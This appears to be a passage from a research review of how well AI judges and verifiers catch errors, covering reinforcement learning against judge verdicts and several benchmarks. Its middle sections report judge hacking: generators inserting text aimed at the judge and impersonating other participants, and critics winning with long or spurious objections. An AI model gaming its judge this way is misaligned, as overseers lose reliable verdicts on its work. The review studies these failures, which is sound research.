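### Training on the verdicts

The simplest way to train on a verifier's verdicts is to collect the answers it accepts and train the generator to imitate them. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the formula for precision to calculate the share of collected answers that are wrong. If the verifier's miss rate is fixed, this share rises as the generator gets weaker, so the models that most need good examples train on the highest share of wrong answers.

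Reinforcement learning goes further, because the generator changes in response to the verdicts and then faces the verifier again. In GRPO, a common method, the generator writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and the verifier gives each one a reward. Training makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

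Training reinforces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts as strongly as it would reinforce a right answer in its place. The reinforcement is strongest when the verifier accepts few other answers in the group. If it accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer scores about 2.5 on this scale. If it accepts six, each scores about 0.5. On a problem that the generator can't solve, a single accepted wrong answer can therefore determine what the generator learns.

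Whether this does lasting harm depends on the kind of error. If the verifier's errors are random, the generator can't learn to exploit them, and on average they only weaken the learning signal, which is proportional to *a* − *m*. One experiment that Gupta and Joshi review reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without the reversals. But if the verifier reliably accepts some kind of wrong answer, the generator can learn to produce more of that kind, which is called judge hacking when the verifier is a judge. Gupta and Joshi find that such training can stall or collapse even when the initial error rate is low.

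### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a judge from the smaller Flash Lite line. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on another model's verdicts.) The problems resembled those of AIME, a high-school math competition. The judge voted eight times on each solution without seeing a reference answer, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. The judge stayed the same throughout training. The researchers used the reference answers only to measure accuracy.

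Flash Lite, the judge, got 66.7% of the validation problems right when it solved them itself. The generator started slightly below that score but overtook it early in training, making Flash Lite a weak verifier.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is the same calculation as the error correlation between two models, applied to the judge's verdicts and the true labels, so 1 means that every verdict is right and 0 means that the verdicts carry no information. For the example verifier that accepts 76 of 80 right answers and 12 of 20 wrong ones, it is

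(76 × 8 − 12 × 4) / √(88 × 12 × 80 × 20) = 0.43

They count a falling coefficient as reward hacking, their broader term for what this report calls judge hacking. But the coefficient also depends on how often the generator is right. If the example verifier's acceptance and miss rates stayed the same while the generator's accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, the coefficient would fall to 0.30 without any hacking. It therefore has to be read together with the generator's accuracy.

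In the runs without a critic, accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge's coefficient kept falling. The generator had learned to add text aimed at the judge, including passages impersonating other participants, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

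Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which reads the solution and argues that it is wrong before the judge votes. The same model acts as generator and critic, and training improves it at both. If the generator gets a reward of 0.75, the critic gets 0.25. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for many more steps, and the judge's coefficient held up much longer. Training on the true answers gave a peak of 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and the peak with true answers.

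The two-point difference at the peak matters less than the stability after it. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, because the reward is still rising. However, some of the stability may come from gentler training, since the runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems. The model did reach a higher accuracy with the critic than without it, so it wasn't merely at an earlier stage of the same decline. There were only three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers.

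A critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems, because the judge tended to favor long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, stopped this. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though accuracy stayed stable. A limit can also keep the critic from explaining some subtle errors, which take more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic trained without a restriction of this kind to hack the judge by default. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and others, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

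Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One version of its instructions required it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on getting them rejected, and late in training it rarely confirmed that a solution was correct. In early tests, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so the critic had to be trained alongside the generator. Hacking emerged faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time.

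In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train only the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it made slow progress when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's response to being told about errors seems to have been more of an obstacle than the critic's ability to find them.

The gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was also much smaller when training used the judge than when it used the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a generator that finds a weakness on a few problems can exploit it on the rest.

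### The capability gap or the judge?

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and hacking came sooner. Letting the generator answer the critic before the verdict made up for most of the loss, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic. They describe reward hacking as a problem that gets worse when the judge is weaker than the generator. But because the generator stayed the same, weakening the judge also widened the gap between them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether hacking came sooner because the judge was worse or because it was further behind the generator.

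*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) varies both the judge and the generator to try to distinguish two accounts of judge hacking. Under the gap account, which fits the model of oversight by Engels and colleagues, hacking depends on the difference in capability between the two models, while under the judge account it depends on how good the judge is, whatever it is judging.

Wang trained two generators, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Each generator was trained against four judges with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The smaller generator was also trained against three other judges, and the larger one against a judge with 0.6 billion parameters, for a total of 12 combinations. The judges saw no reference answer and replied "Yes" or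 "No" without reasoning first. The reward was a calibrated measure of how strongly the judge favored "Yes".

When the 0.5-billion-parameter generator trained against Qwen2.5-3B, the share of its held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the generator's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. By the end, at least 66 of every 100 answers were both wrong and accepted. A 1-billion-parameter judge from the OLMo-2 family ended up accepting nearly every answer, and accuracy fell to 2%. No combination of generator and judge raised average held-out accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage.

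The judges did not cause all of that failure. Wang repeated the training with true answers as the reward, and the larger generator gained 5 points, but the smaller one gained only 2, which is within the margin of error. So the judge didn't cause the smaller generator's failure to improve, but it probably did cause the fall to 25%, because the true-answer runs ended at 32%.

Most of the answers that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong solutions. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic error and 28 misread a quantity. Such errors make hacking harder to notice by looking at the answers than in the Gemini experiment, where the generator learned to address the judge directly.

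To compare the combinations, Wang measured how far the miss rate had risen from its starting value toward 100%. The table shows the estimated number of steps the miss rate took to cover half that distance, and the average share of the distance covered between steps 101 and 150.

| Judge | Steps to halfway, 0.5B generator | Steps to halfway, 1.5B generator | Share covered, 0.5B | Share covered, 1.5B |
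|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 | 21 | 98% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39 | 46 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 | 37 | 82% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 192 | 90 | 37% | 41% |

Before seeing the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two pairs of judge-generator combinations to test the gap account. The gap compares the judge's skill at ranking right answers above wrong ones with the generator's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. The gap account predicts that, in each pair, the judge with the larger lead over its generator will take at least as long to be half fooled. In both pairs it was half fooled sooner. In the first, Qwen2.5-3B led the 0.5-billion-parameter generator by 2.40 and was half fooled after 26 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B led the 1.5-billion-parameter generator by 1.49 and took 90 steps. In the second, Qwen2.5-1.5B led the smaller generator by 1.76 and took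 19 steps, while Qwen2.5-3B led the larger one by 0.99 and took 37.

Each pair changes both the generator and the judge, so the rows of the table, where only the generator changes, are a useful second test. The larger generator shrinks the judge's lead, so hacking should be faster with it if that lead matters. Under three of the judges, hacking was about as fast or slower. Under Qwen2.5-7B it was faster, but three of the four runs with the smaller generator never reached the halfway point, so the figure of 192 is an extrapolation. At a threshold of 30% instead of half, the two generators took 49 and 45 steps. Changing the judge while keeping the generator the same, as each column does, has a much larger effect.

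A judge's quality depends on more than its size. With the 0.5-billion-parameter generator, the miss rate covered 37% of the distance under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 67% under an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% under a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge.

Across all 12 combinations, the depth of hacking had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, and −0.30 with the gap. The difference between these correlations isn't statistically clear, and neither variable's correlation with the speed of hacking is clearly different from zero. With only two generators, the gap and the judge's skill are nearly the same variable.

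The experiment's main limit is that it barely tests verifiers weaker than the generator. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge is at least as large as the generator. In the other, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge solved nearly as many problems as the generator (58.5% versus 61%). That judge began to fail no sooner than a larger one paired with the same generator, but it comes from a different family, which could hide an effect of the gap between judge and generator. All the models are small, the judges couldn't reason, and the experiment used only one kind of task.

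The two studies used very different models, tasks and judging methods, but both support the conclusion that, for a given generator, a worse judge gets hacked sooner or more thoroughly. In both, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy stalled or fell, so rising approval is not evidence of progress. Neither study shows that the gap in ability between generator and judge has an effect of its own. Kenton and colleagues never varied the generator, and Wang varied it almost entirely within the range where the judge is stronger. The gap could still matter a great deal once the generator is far stronger than the judge. In Zhou and colleagues' grid, the same judge caught fewer errors from stronger generators, and training rewards a generator for finding the errors that its judge can't catch.

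Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure of a judge's quality. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter generator to occasionally produce 14 kinds of worthless answer, then trained it against seven judges that could see the reference answer. For each kind, they multiplied how often the generator produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where hacking occurred, the kind with the highest product was the first to increase sharply. The kind that the judge accepted most often increased first in only six of them.

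Of two closely related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% compared with 93.3%) was hacked in all three runs on hard problems, while the other was hacked in only one. No hacking occurred on easy problems, where a wrong answer that the judge accepts has to compete with many right ones. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tendency to give such wrong answers, because the unmodified generator produced them too rarely for any to become common within 300 steps. A separate experiment would be needed to measure how often a generator finds a judge's weaknesses without that help, and whether more capable generators do so more often.

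## Benchmarks made from errors that strong models really made

The most direct way to find out what a verifier misses is to show it mistakes that a strong model made while attempting a task. Researchers collect the model's attempts, have experts or an answer key mark them, and ask verifiers to find the faults without seeing the marks. Zhou and colleagues built their grid this way, using answer keys. Marking the attempts is the hard part, because an answer key usually covers only the final answer, and without a key, people have to do by hand the same job that is difficult for verifiers.

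### Right and wrong answers from one model

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses answer keys and automatic tests instead of expert markers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and only questions that it answered both rightly and wrongly were kept. The benchmark contains 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and judges must pick the right one. The pairs cover college-level knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42).

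One question is about how much information a noisy channel can carry when the noise has a power of 1 and the total output power, including noise, is at most 2. Treating 2 as the power of the signal alone gives the wrong answer, 0.79 bits. Subtracting the noise first gives the right answer, 0.5 bits. Both answers come from the same formula and correct arithmetic, so a judge has to go back to the question to see which is right.

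Taking both answers from one model removes some easy cues. If the answers came from different models, a judge could spot a weaker model's obvious mistake, go by style, or favor its own answers. But the set includes only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, which makes it unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge. Tan and colleagues found that many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing, though GPT-4o's result is partly due to how they chose the questions.

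Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped. It got credit for picking the right answer both times, or for picking it once and calling a tie the other time. A judge that never calls a tie and guesses at random each time would get 25% of the pairs right, while one that picks an answer at random and sticks to it would get 50%.

Judging pairs is easier than ordinary checking in one respect, because exactly one of the two answers is wrong. The judge can choose the better-looking answer without deciding whether either is right. The scores therefore don't translate into acceptance or detection rates.

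JudgeBench is now mainly of historical interest because its errors come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A high score from a 2026 judge would show that it can catch GPT-4o's mistakes, but would be little evidence that it can catch those of current models. The procedure is automatic, though, so anyone can repeat it with a newer generator if they can find questions with known answers that the generator sometimes gets wrong.

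### Proofs marked step by step

A solution can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, and a proof has no final answer to compare with a key. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore had people mark every step. Its 80 problems come from ten recent mathematics competitions. About half are from the 2023 and 2024 shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the others include problems from the 2025 IMO and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Nearly four in five of the items are open-ended, so a verifier can't judge them from a memorized answer.

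GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one step-by-step solution per problem without tools. Pandit and colleagues dropped solutions that were garbled or that crammed the argument into a few long steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing the grades took another 63, for a total of more than 500 hours.

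The annotators accepted a step only if it was correct and properly justified, and if any theorem it used applied. They counted a step as faulty if it depended on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was fine. They marked 780 steps as faulty, but there were far fewer separate mistakes, because one early mistake can make every step after it faulty. Only 42 of the 200 solutions had no faulty steps.

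Twenty-nine verifiers then judged the steps. The table shows eight of them. A verifier accepts a solution if it accepts every step and rejects it otherwise. The last column gives the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier's first objection fell on the first step that the annotators had marked as faulty. (It follows from the published averages by simple arithmetic.)

| Verifier | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps rejected | Sound solutions accepted | Faulty solutions rejected | First faulty step located |
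|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 81% | 91% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 88% | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 98% | 59% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% | 86% | 50% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% | 90% | 32% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 98% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 98% | 16% | 4% |

Nearly all the difference between good and bad verifiers is in the detection rates. The worst ones accept almost every step, sound or not. Llama-3.3-70B still has a balanced accuracy of 54% on the steps, which sounds only mediocre. Pandit and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate *a* and the detection rate *d*,

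2*ad* / (*a* + *d*)

which is low if either rate is low. By this measure Llama scores 18% and GPT-5 scores 86%.

The verification gain shows how much this matters to a user. Without checking, 21% of the solutions are sound. GPT-5 accepts 46 solutions, of which 36 (78%) are sound. Llama accepts 173, of which 41 (24%) are sound, so its check raises the sound share by less than 3 percentage points.

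A verifier can reject a faulty solution without having checked it well. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 faulty solutions, but in 41 of those cases its first objection was to a different step from the one the annotators had picked. For Claude Sonnet 4, this happened in 55 of 93 rejections. Some of these verdicts may rest on a real fault, since a verifier can miss the original mistake and notice one of its consequences. Others are probably objections to a sound step in a solution that was faulty elsewhere. The last column of the table is more useful for someone who has to repair the proof.

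Two of the errors that a verifier called Seed-OSS-36B missed were gaps in reasoning. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two polynomials to be identical but showed only that they agree at a single point. (The polynomials *x* and *x*² agree at *x* = 1 but are not identical.) The verifier accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In the other solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Neither solution contradicts itself where the gap occurs.

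Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking of the verifiers roughly follows their skill at solving hard mathematics problems, and suggest that a verifier may need a certain level of that skill to catch such errors at all. However, the small open model gpt-oss-20B rejected 57% of the faulty steps, compared with 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Verifiers also score far lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark that likewise asks for the first faulty step. When asked directly to name that step, Llama-3.3-70B has a harmonic mean of 58 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that scores individual steps, falls from 78 to 37. ProcessBench has easier problems and weaker generators, so the drop can't be attributed to better-hidden errors alone.

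The closest newer evidence is Kong and colleagues' benchmark of model-written proofs, on which the detection rates of 2026 verifiers still varied widely.

### Which model's errors get through

The three generators also checked their own and one another's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three to catch, as expected from Zhou and colleagues' grid, since Sonnet was the weakest generator. Only 4 of its 72 solutions were sound throughout, compared with 38 of the 128 from the other two models.

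As a verifier, Sonnet accepted nearly everything that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, including the errors. Its overall detection rate of 44% is misleading because it includes Sonnet's own solutions, where it caught a larger share of the errors. A weak verifier would normally check the work of stronger models, such as the other two.

GPT-5 produced more fully sound solutions than Gemini did, but both models caught Gemini's errors less often than GPT-5's. Gemini's results therefore fit the finding that models are poor at checking their own work, while GPT-5's don't. Gemini also accepted 93% of its own sound steps, compared with 85% of GPT-5's.

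This is weaker evidence about the capability gap than the grid, which compared wrong answers to the same problems. Here, Sonnet failed on nearly every problem, including the easier ones, while the stronger models' errors presumably come from harder problems. The marking rule also affects the results, because a model that goes wrong early leaves a long run of faulty steps, and a verifier that recognizes the mistake can reject them all.

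Pandit and colleagues also compared, for each problem, the share of steps a model got right as a solver with the share it judged correctly when checking its own solution. The second share was almost always higher, so they suggest that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check. But this test is very easy to pass. A verifier that accepts every step is right about exactly the sound ones, so its two shares are equal, and it only has to reject more faulty steps than sound ones to come out ahead. The comparison also covers only models checking themselves, so it doesn't show how well a weaker model would check a stronger one.

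### Single requirements in long agent work

Frontier judges look much better on RuVerBench, a benchmark of agents' work by Peng and colleagues. For each item, the judge decides whether the work meets one specific requirement, such as a rule that a coding agent must read a file before editing it, rather than whether the whole work is right. The benchmark has 1,615 such checks on research reports from systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research and Gemini 3 Pro, and 843 on coding agents' logs from GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax 2.1. The requirements come from earlier benchmarks in which people had written or validated them.

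A hired team and an internal group each labeled every item without seeing the other's labels. They agreed on 90.4% of the items, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labeling took about 500 hours, much of it spent reading logs with as many as 180 turns. The table gives balanced accuracy against the final labels.

| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
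| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges are roughly as accurate as a careful person, even though the comparison favors the people because the final labels started out as theirs. One likely reason the judges do so well is that each check is narrow and the evidence is somewhere in the text, so they don't have to know how to do the research or write the program. Length still hurts the weaker judges. GPT-5.4 scores 2 points lower on logs than on reports, while gpt-oss-20B scores 13 points lower.

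These results are less informative about weak verifiers than the table might suggest, because the top judges are probably at least as capable as most of the generators. GPT-5.4, for instance, is a later version of GPT-5.2, which wrote some of the logs. Peng and colleagues split the results by generator and found that the judges ranked in a similar order each time (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.89), but they don't report whether the judges missed more of the stronger generators' failures.

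Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes by hand and found two main kinds. In one, "partial satisfaction", the judge takes some relevant evidence as proof that the work meets the whole requirement, so it misses the error. In a simplified example, an agent is required not to reveal its hidden instructions. A user asks it to paste a secret key from a settings file, and the agent refuses but cites one of those instructions. The judge passes the agent because it protected the key. In a real case, the instructions called for output in Chinese, but the judge DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

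In "requirement expansion", the judge adds a condition of its own and rejects acceptable work. One research answer described a GitHub filter for suggestions that match public code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the answer down because it didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard, although the requirement didn't ask for those words.

The three frontier judges' errors overlapped little (16.1% on reports and 20.6% on logs), partly because the judges differed in strictness, and those differences changed with the material. GPT-5.4 was the strict judge on coding logs but was more lenient on research reports, where Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one about facts and formatting.

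Asking the same judge again removes only some of its errors. Peng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B nine times on a sample of the coding requirements. Most of its verdicts were wrong on about a fifth of them, and taking a majority vote on those makes a wrong result more likely. Its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. The other five judges in this test scored 0.6 to 4.0 points higher with nine.

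### Proposals with no answer key

All these benchmarks test judgments that have an objectively right answer, even if it takes an expert to find it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judges on comparisons that may not have a right answer. They asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, and counted a choice as correct if it matched an experienced researcher's preference.

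Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions that might motivate such research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them scored the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least 2 points apart. That left 92 pairs.

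Such heavy filtering was necessary because, before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given preference 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement was 68% for confident preferences after discussion and 77% for the final 92 pairs. The 77% serves as the estimate of human performance. It combines scores from different people because often no single other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%.

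Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, with 60%, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even the 60% is uncertain, because the margin of error with 92 pairs is about 10 points either way, and the best of 19 models that each guessed once per pair would typically score about 60%. Baig and colleagues averaged over two prompts and both orders of the proposals, which makes such a high score less likely to occur by luck. Better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer.

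Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues caution that it is difficult to compare the models with one another using so few pairs.

Some of the low scores arose because models tended to prefer the more direct answer when both proposals answered the same question, although their instructions told them not to focus on directness. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of this kind. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right, which implies that it got only about a quarter of these 18 right. The order of the proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

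The labels may also be part of the problem. The researchers had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this kind of setup provides enough resources for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers could all prefer the same one and still be wrong about which project would have worked.

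Models do much better on a related skill when the outcome is measurable. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate, fixed model wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model's failure to match researchers' preferences is therefore poor evidence that it can't do research well. The result doesn't show that the TASTE labels are wrong, because a researcher who runs experiments can discover and correct bad hunches, while a judge of proposals gets no such feedback.

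### What natural errors give and what they cost

Natural errors, like the missing case in Claude Sonnet 4's proof, come from the same reasoning as the work around them, so they test a verifier on the kind of fault it will face in use. They also appear in realistic proportions, so a benchmark can show which kinds are common as well as which are hard to catch. Because the model that made each error is known, researchers can also test whether stronger models' errors are harder to find, which planted errors can't show directly.

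The errors in these benchmarks are real, but their mix isn't quite what a user would see. The generators in Hard2Verify had to write in numbered steps, and for every benchmark, researchers discarded some of the material, for instance because it was ambiguous or badly formatted.

Expert time is the main resource needed to build these benchmarks. Marking a Hard2Verify solution took about two and a half hours on average, or a little over three hours for each faulty solution found. RuVerBench labels took only about 12 minutes each, because each label covers only one requirement. TASTE took roughly 90 hours of researchers' time to produce 92 usable pairs.

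Finding errors takes more expert time as generators improve. Suppose a future model gets 95% of the Hard2Verify problems right and its solutions take just as long to mark. The experts would then have to mark 20 solutions, on average, to find a faulty one, which would take about 50 hours. A benchmark with fewer errors would measure the detection rate much less precisely. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way with 158 faulty solutions, but about 22 points with 20, which is too wide to tell a mediocre verifier from a good one. Harder problems would yield more errors, but their solutions take longer to mark, and fewer people can mark them.

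The benchmarks also go out of date in two ways. First, the errors in Hard2Verify come from 2025 models, and a verifier that catches them all could still miss the errors of a late-2026 model. Second, the competition problems and their official solutions have become ordinary training material. A newer verifier may have been trained on a correct proof of the problem it is checking, which helps even when there is no final answer to memorize. Its score could then be higher than it would be on a new problem, where a weak verifier can rely only on its own mathematical ability.

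## Benchmarks made from planted errors

Planting errors avoids most of the marking that makes natural errors expensive to collect, because the researcher already knows where each error is. The researcher takes work that seems sound, inserts an error, checks that the result is wrong and that nothing else has changed, and tests whether a verifier finds the error. Most of these studies report recall, the share of planted errors that the verifier finds. This is a detection rate per error rather than per answer.

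### Planting an error

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) applies the method to 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Each paper has a clean copy and three altered ones. An altered copy contains up to four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the citations and one of a more general kind. Errors can be subtle, clear or blatant, and each combination of type and severity occurs once among the three copies. The total is 357 errors instead of 360 because one paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors. A program checks each edit, and edits that fail are redone.

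A program can confirm that only the intended passage changed. Confirming that the new passage is wrong is harder, because an altered assumption may be harmless. Someone who knows the subject has to check this, so planting errors doesn't completely remove the need for experts.

The original work may already contain errors before any are planted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over 2,500 published papers from three machine-learning venues and reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Some of those are presumably false alarms, but if even half are real, a typical "clean" copy contains about two unplanted errors. If a verifier reports one of them, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. Planted errors are therefore better for measuring what a verifier misses than how often it objects to sound work.

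The person who plants the errors also decides how hard they are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, working from a list of 62 kinds of error. The first set was too easy, and the models found them at once. Litvak made later versions harder, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. The table shows seven of the systems tested on the final set.

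| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right, so the ranking may partly reward systems for making more comments. All the systems together caught 93 errors, but the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

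All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. One paper had lost both its statement about preregistration and its assurance that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission. Like the missing case in a proof, these omissions leave no false statement in the text.

Litvak cites a study in which Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago planted errors in papers from eight fields. The group's best configuration found 71.6% of them. This is close to Litvak's 71%, but the two figures are hard to compare because each depends on how subtle the planted errors were.

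### CRED and the 99% score

The highest score on planted errors comes from economics. Between January and April 2026, Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), based at the University of Zurich, had AI write 1,000 papers estimating the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Having economists review them all would have cost too much, so *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measures how well language models can review the papers instead.

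Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott first wrote a codebook called CRED, for Classification of Research Errors and Defects. It covers claims that are either true or false and that a verifier could in principle check. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 15 percentage points, with a *p*-value of 0.02, from a particular kind of regression on data downloaded from the US Census Bureau. Any of those details could be wrong, and a reliable verifier should report the ones that are. They don't claim that the codebook, now at version 0.92, covers every error such a paper could contain. They expect to revise it many times, as has happened with the international classification of diseases.

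The benchmark then measures recall, the share of true errors of the kinds in the codebook that a verifier detects. By September 2026 it had tested 80 configurations, meaning models with particular settings. The first "reasoning" models, about eighteen months earlier, had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026 the best models detected five errors in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year.

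The 99% figure comes from a pool in which each paper has one error to find, so it doesn't show that verification of this kind of research is close to solved in ordinary use, even for the errors in the codebook. Recall drops when a paper contains more than one error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested this on 18 of the configurations, which leave out some of the newest models, so it is unclear how far the leader's 99% would fall. Recall might drop because a verifier searches less carefully after finding a serious error, or because it concentrates on the more conspicuous of two.

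Recall should also be reported with precision, the share of reported errors that are real. An expert judged whether the errors reported by Codex 5.5 at high effort were real. That model had the best recall when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott chose one for this test, but the model that reached 99% recall has no matching precision figure. The verifiers' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

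Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report by *The Economist* that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier over the 1,000 APE papers. The verifier found errors in every paper, and at least one severe error in 842 of them. If that is roughly right, few papers have only a single error, and the 99% applies to a rare case.

The finding that "none was error-free" is hard to judge without knowing the verifier's false alarm rate. False alarms accumulate across the many kinds of error checked, as they do across the steps of a long solution, so the finding is weak evidence by itself. The count of severe errors is more informative if the verifier reserves that label for clear cases.

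*The Economist* also had Refine, the company behind Refine.ink, check 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, using several models and a human reviewer. Refine flagged 4,158 issues and found a grave error in about one paper in ten. The magazine says the checking differed too much for a direct comparison with the 842.

### Two reviewers and 150 errors

Pooling helped in Litvak's test, but each extra system also added a review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) asks whether, with only two reviews available, it is better to use two different models or the same one twice.

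The study used 30 documents apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a false fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function. Claude reviewed the documents in four ways, for instance in the conversation that had produced them or in a fresh session. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them with and without the original request. Running each of these ten conditions three times on every document produced 900 reviews. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

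Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

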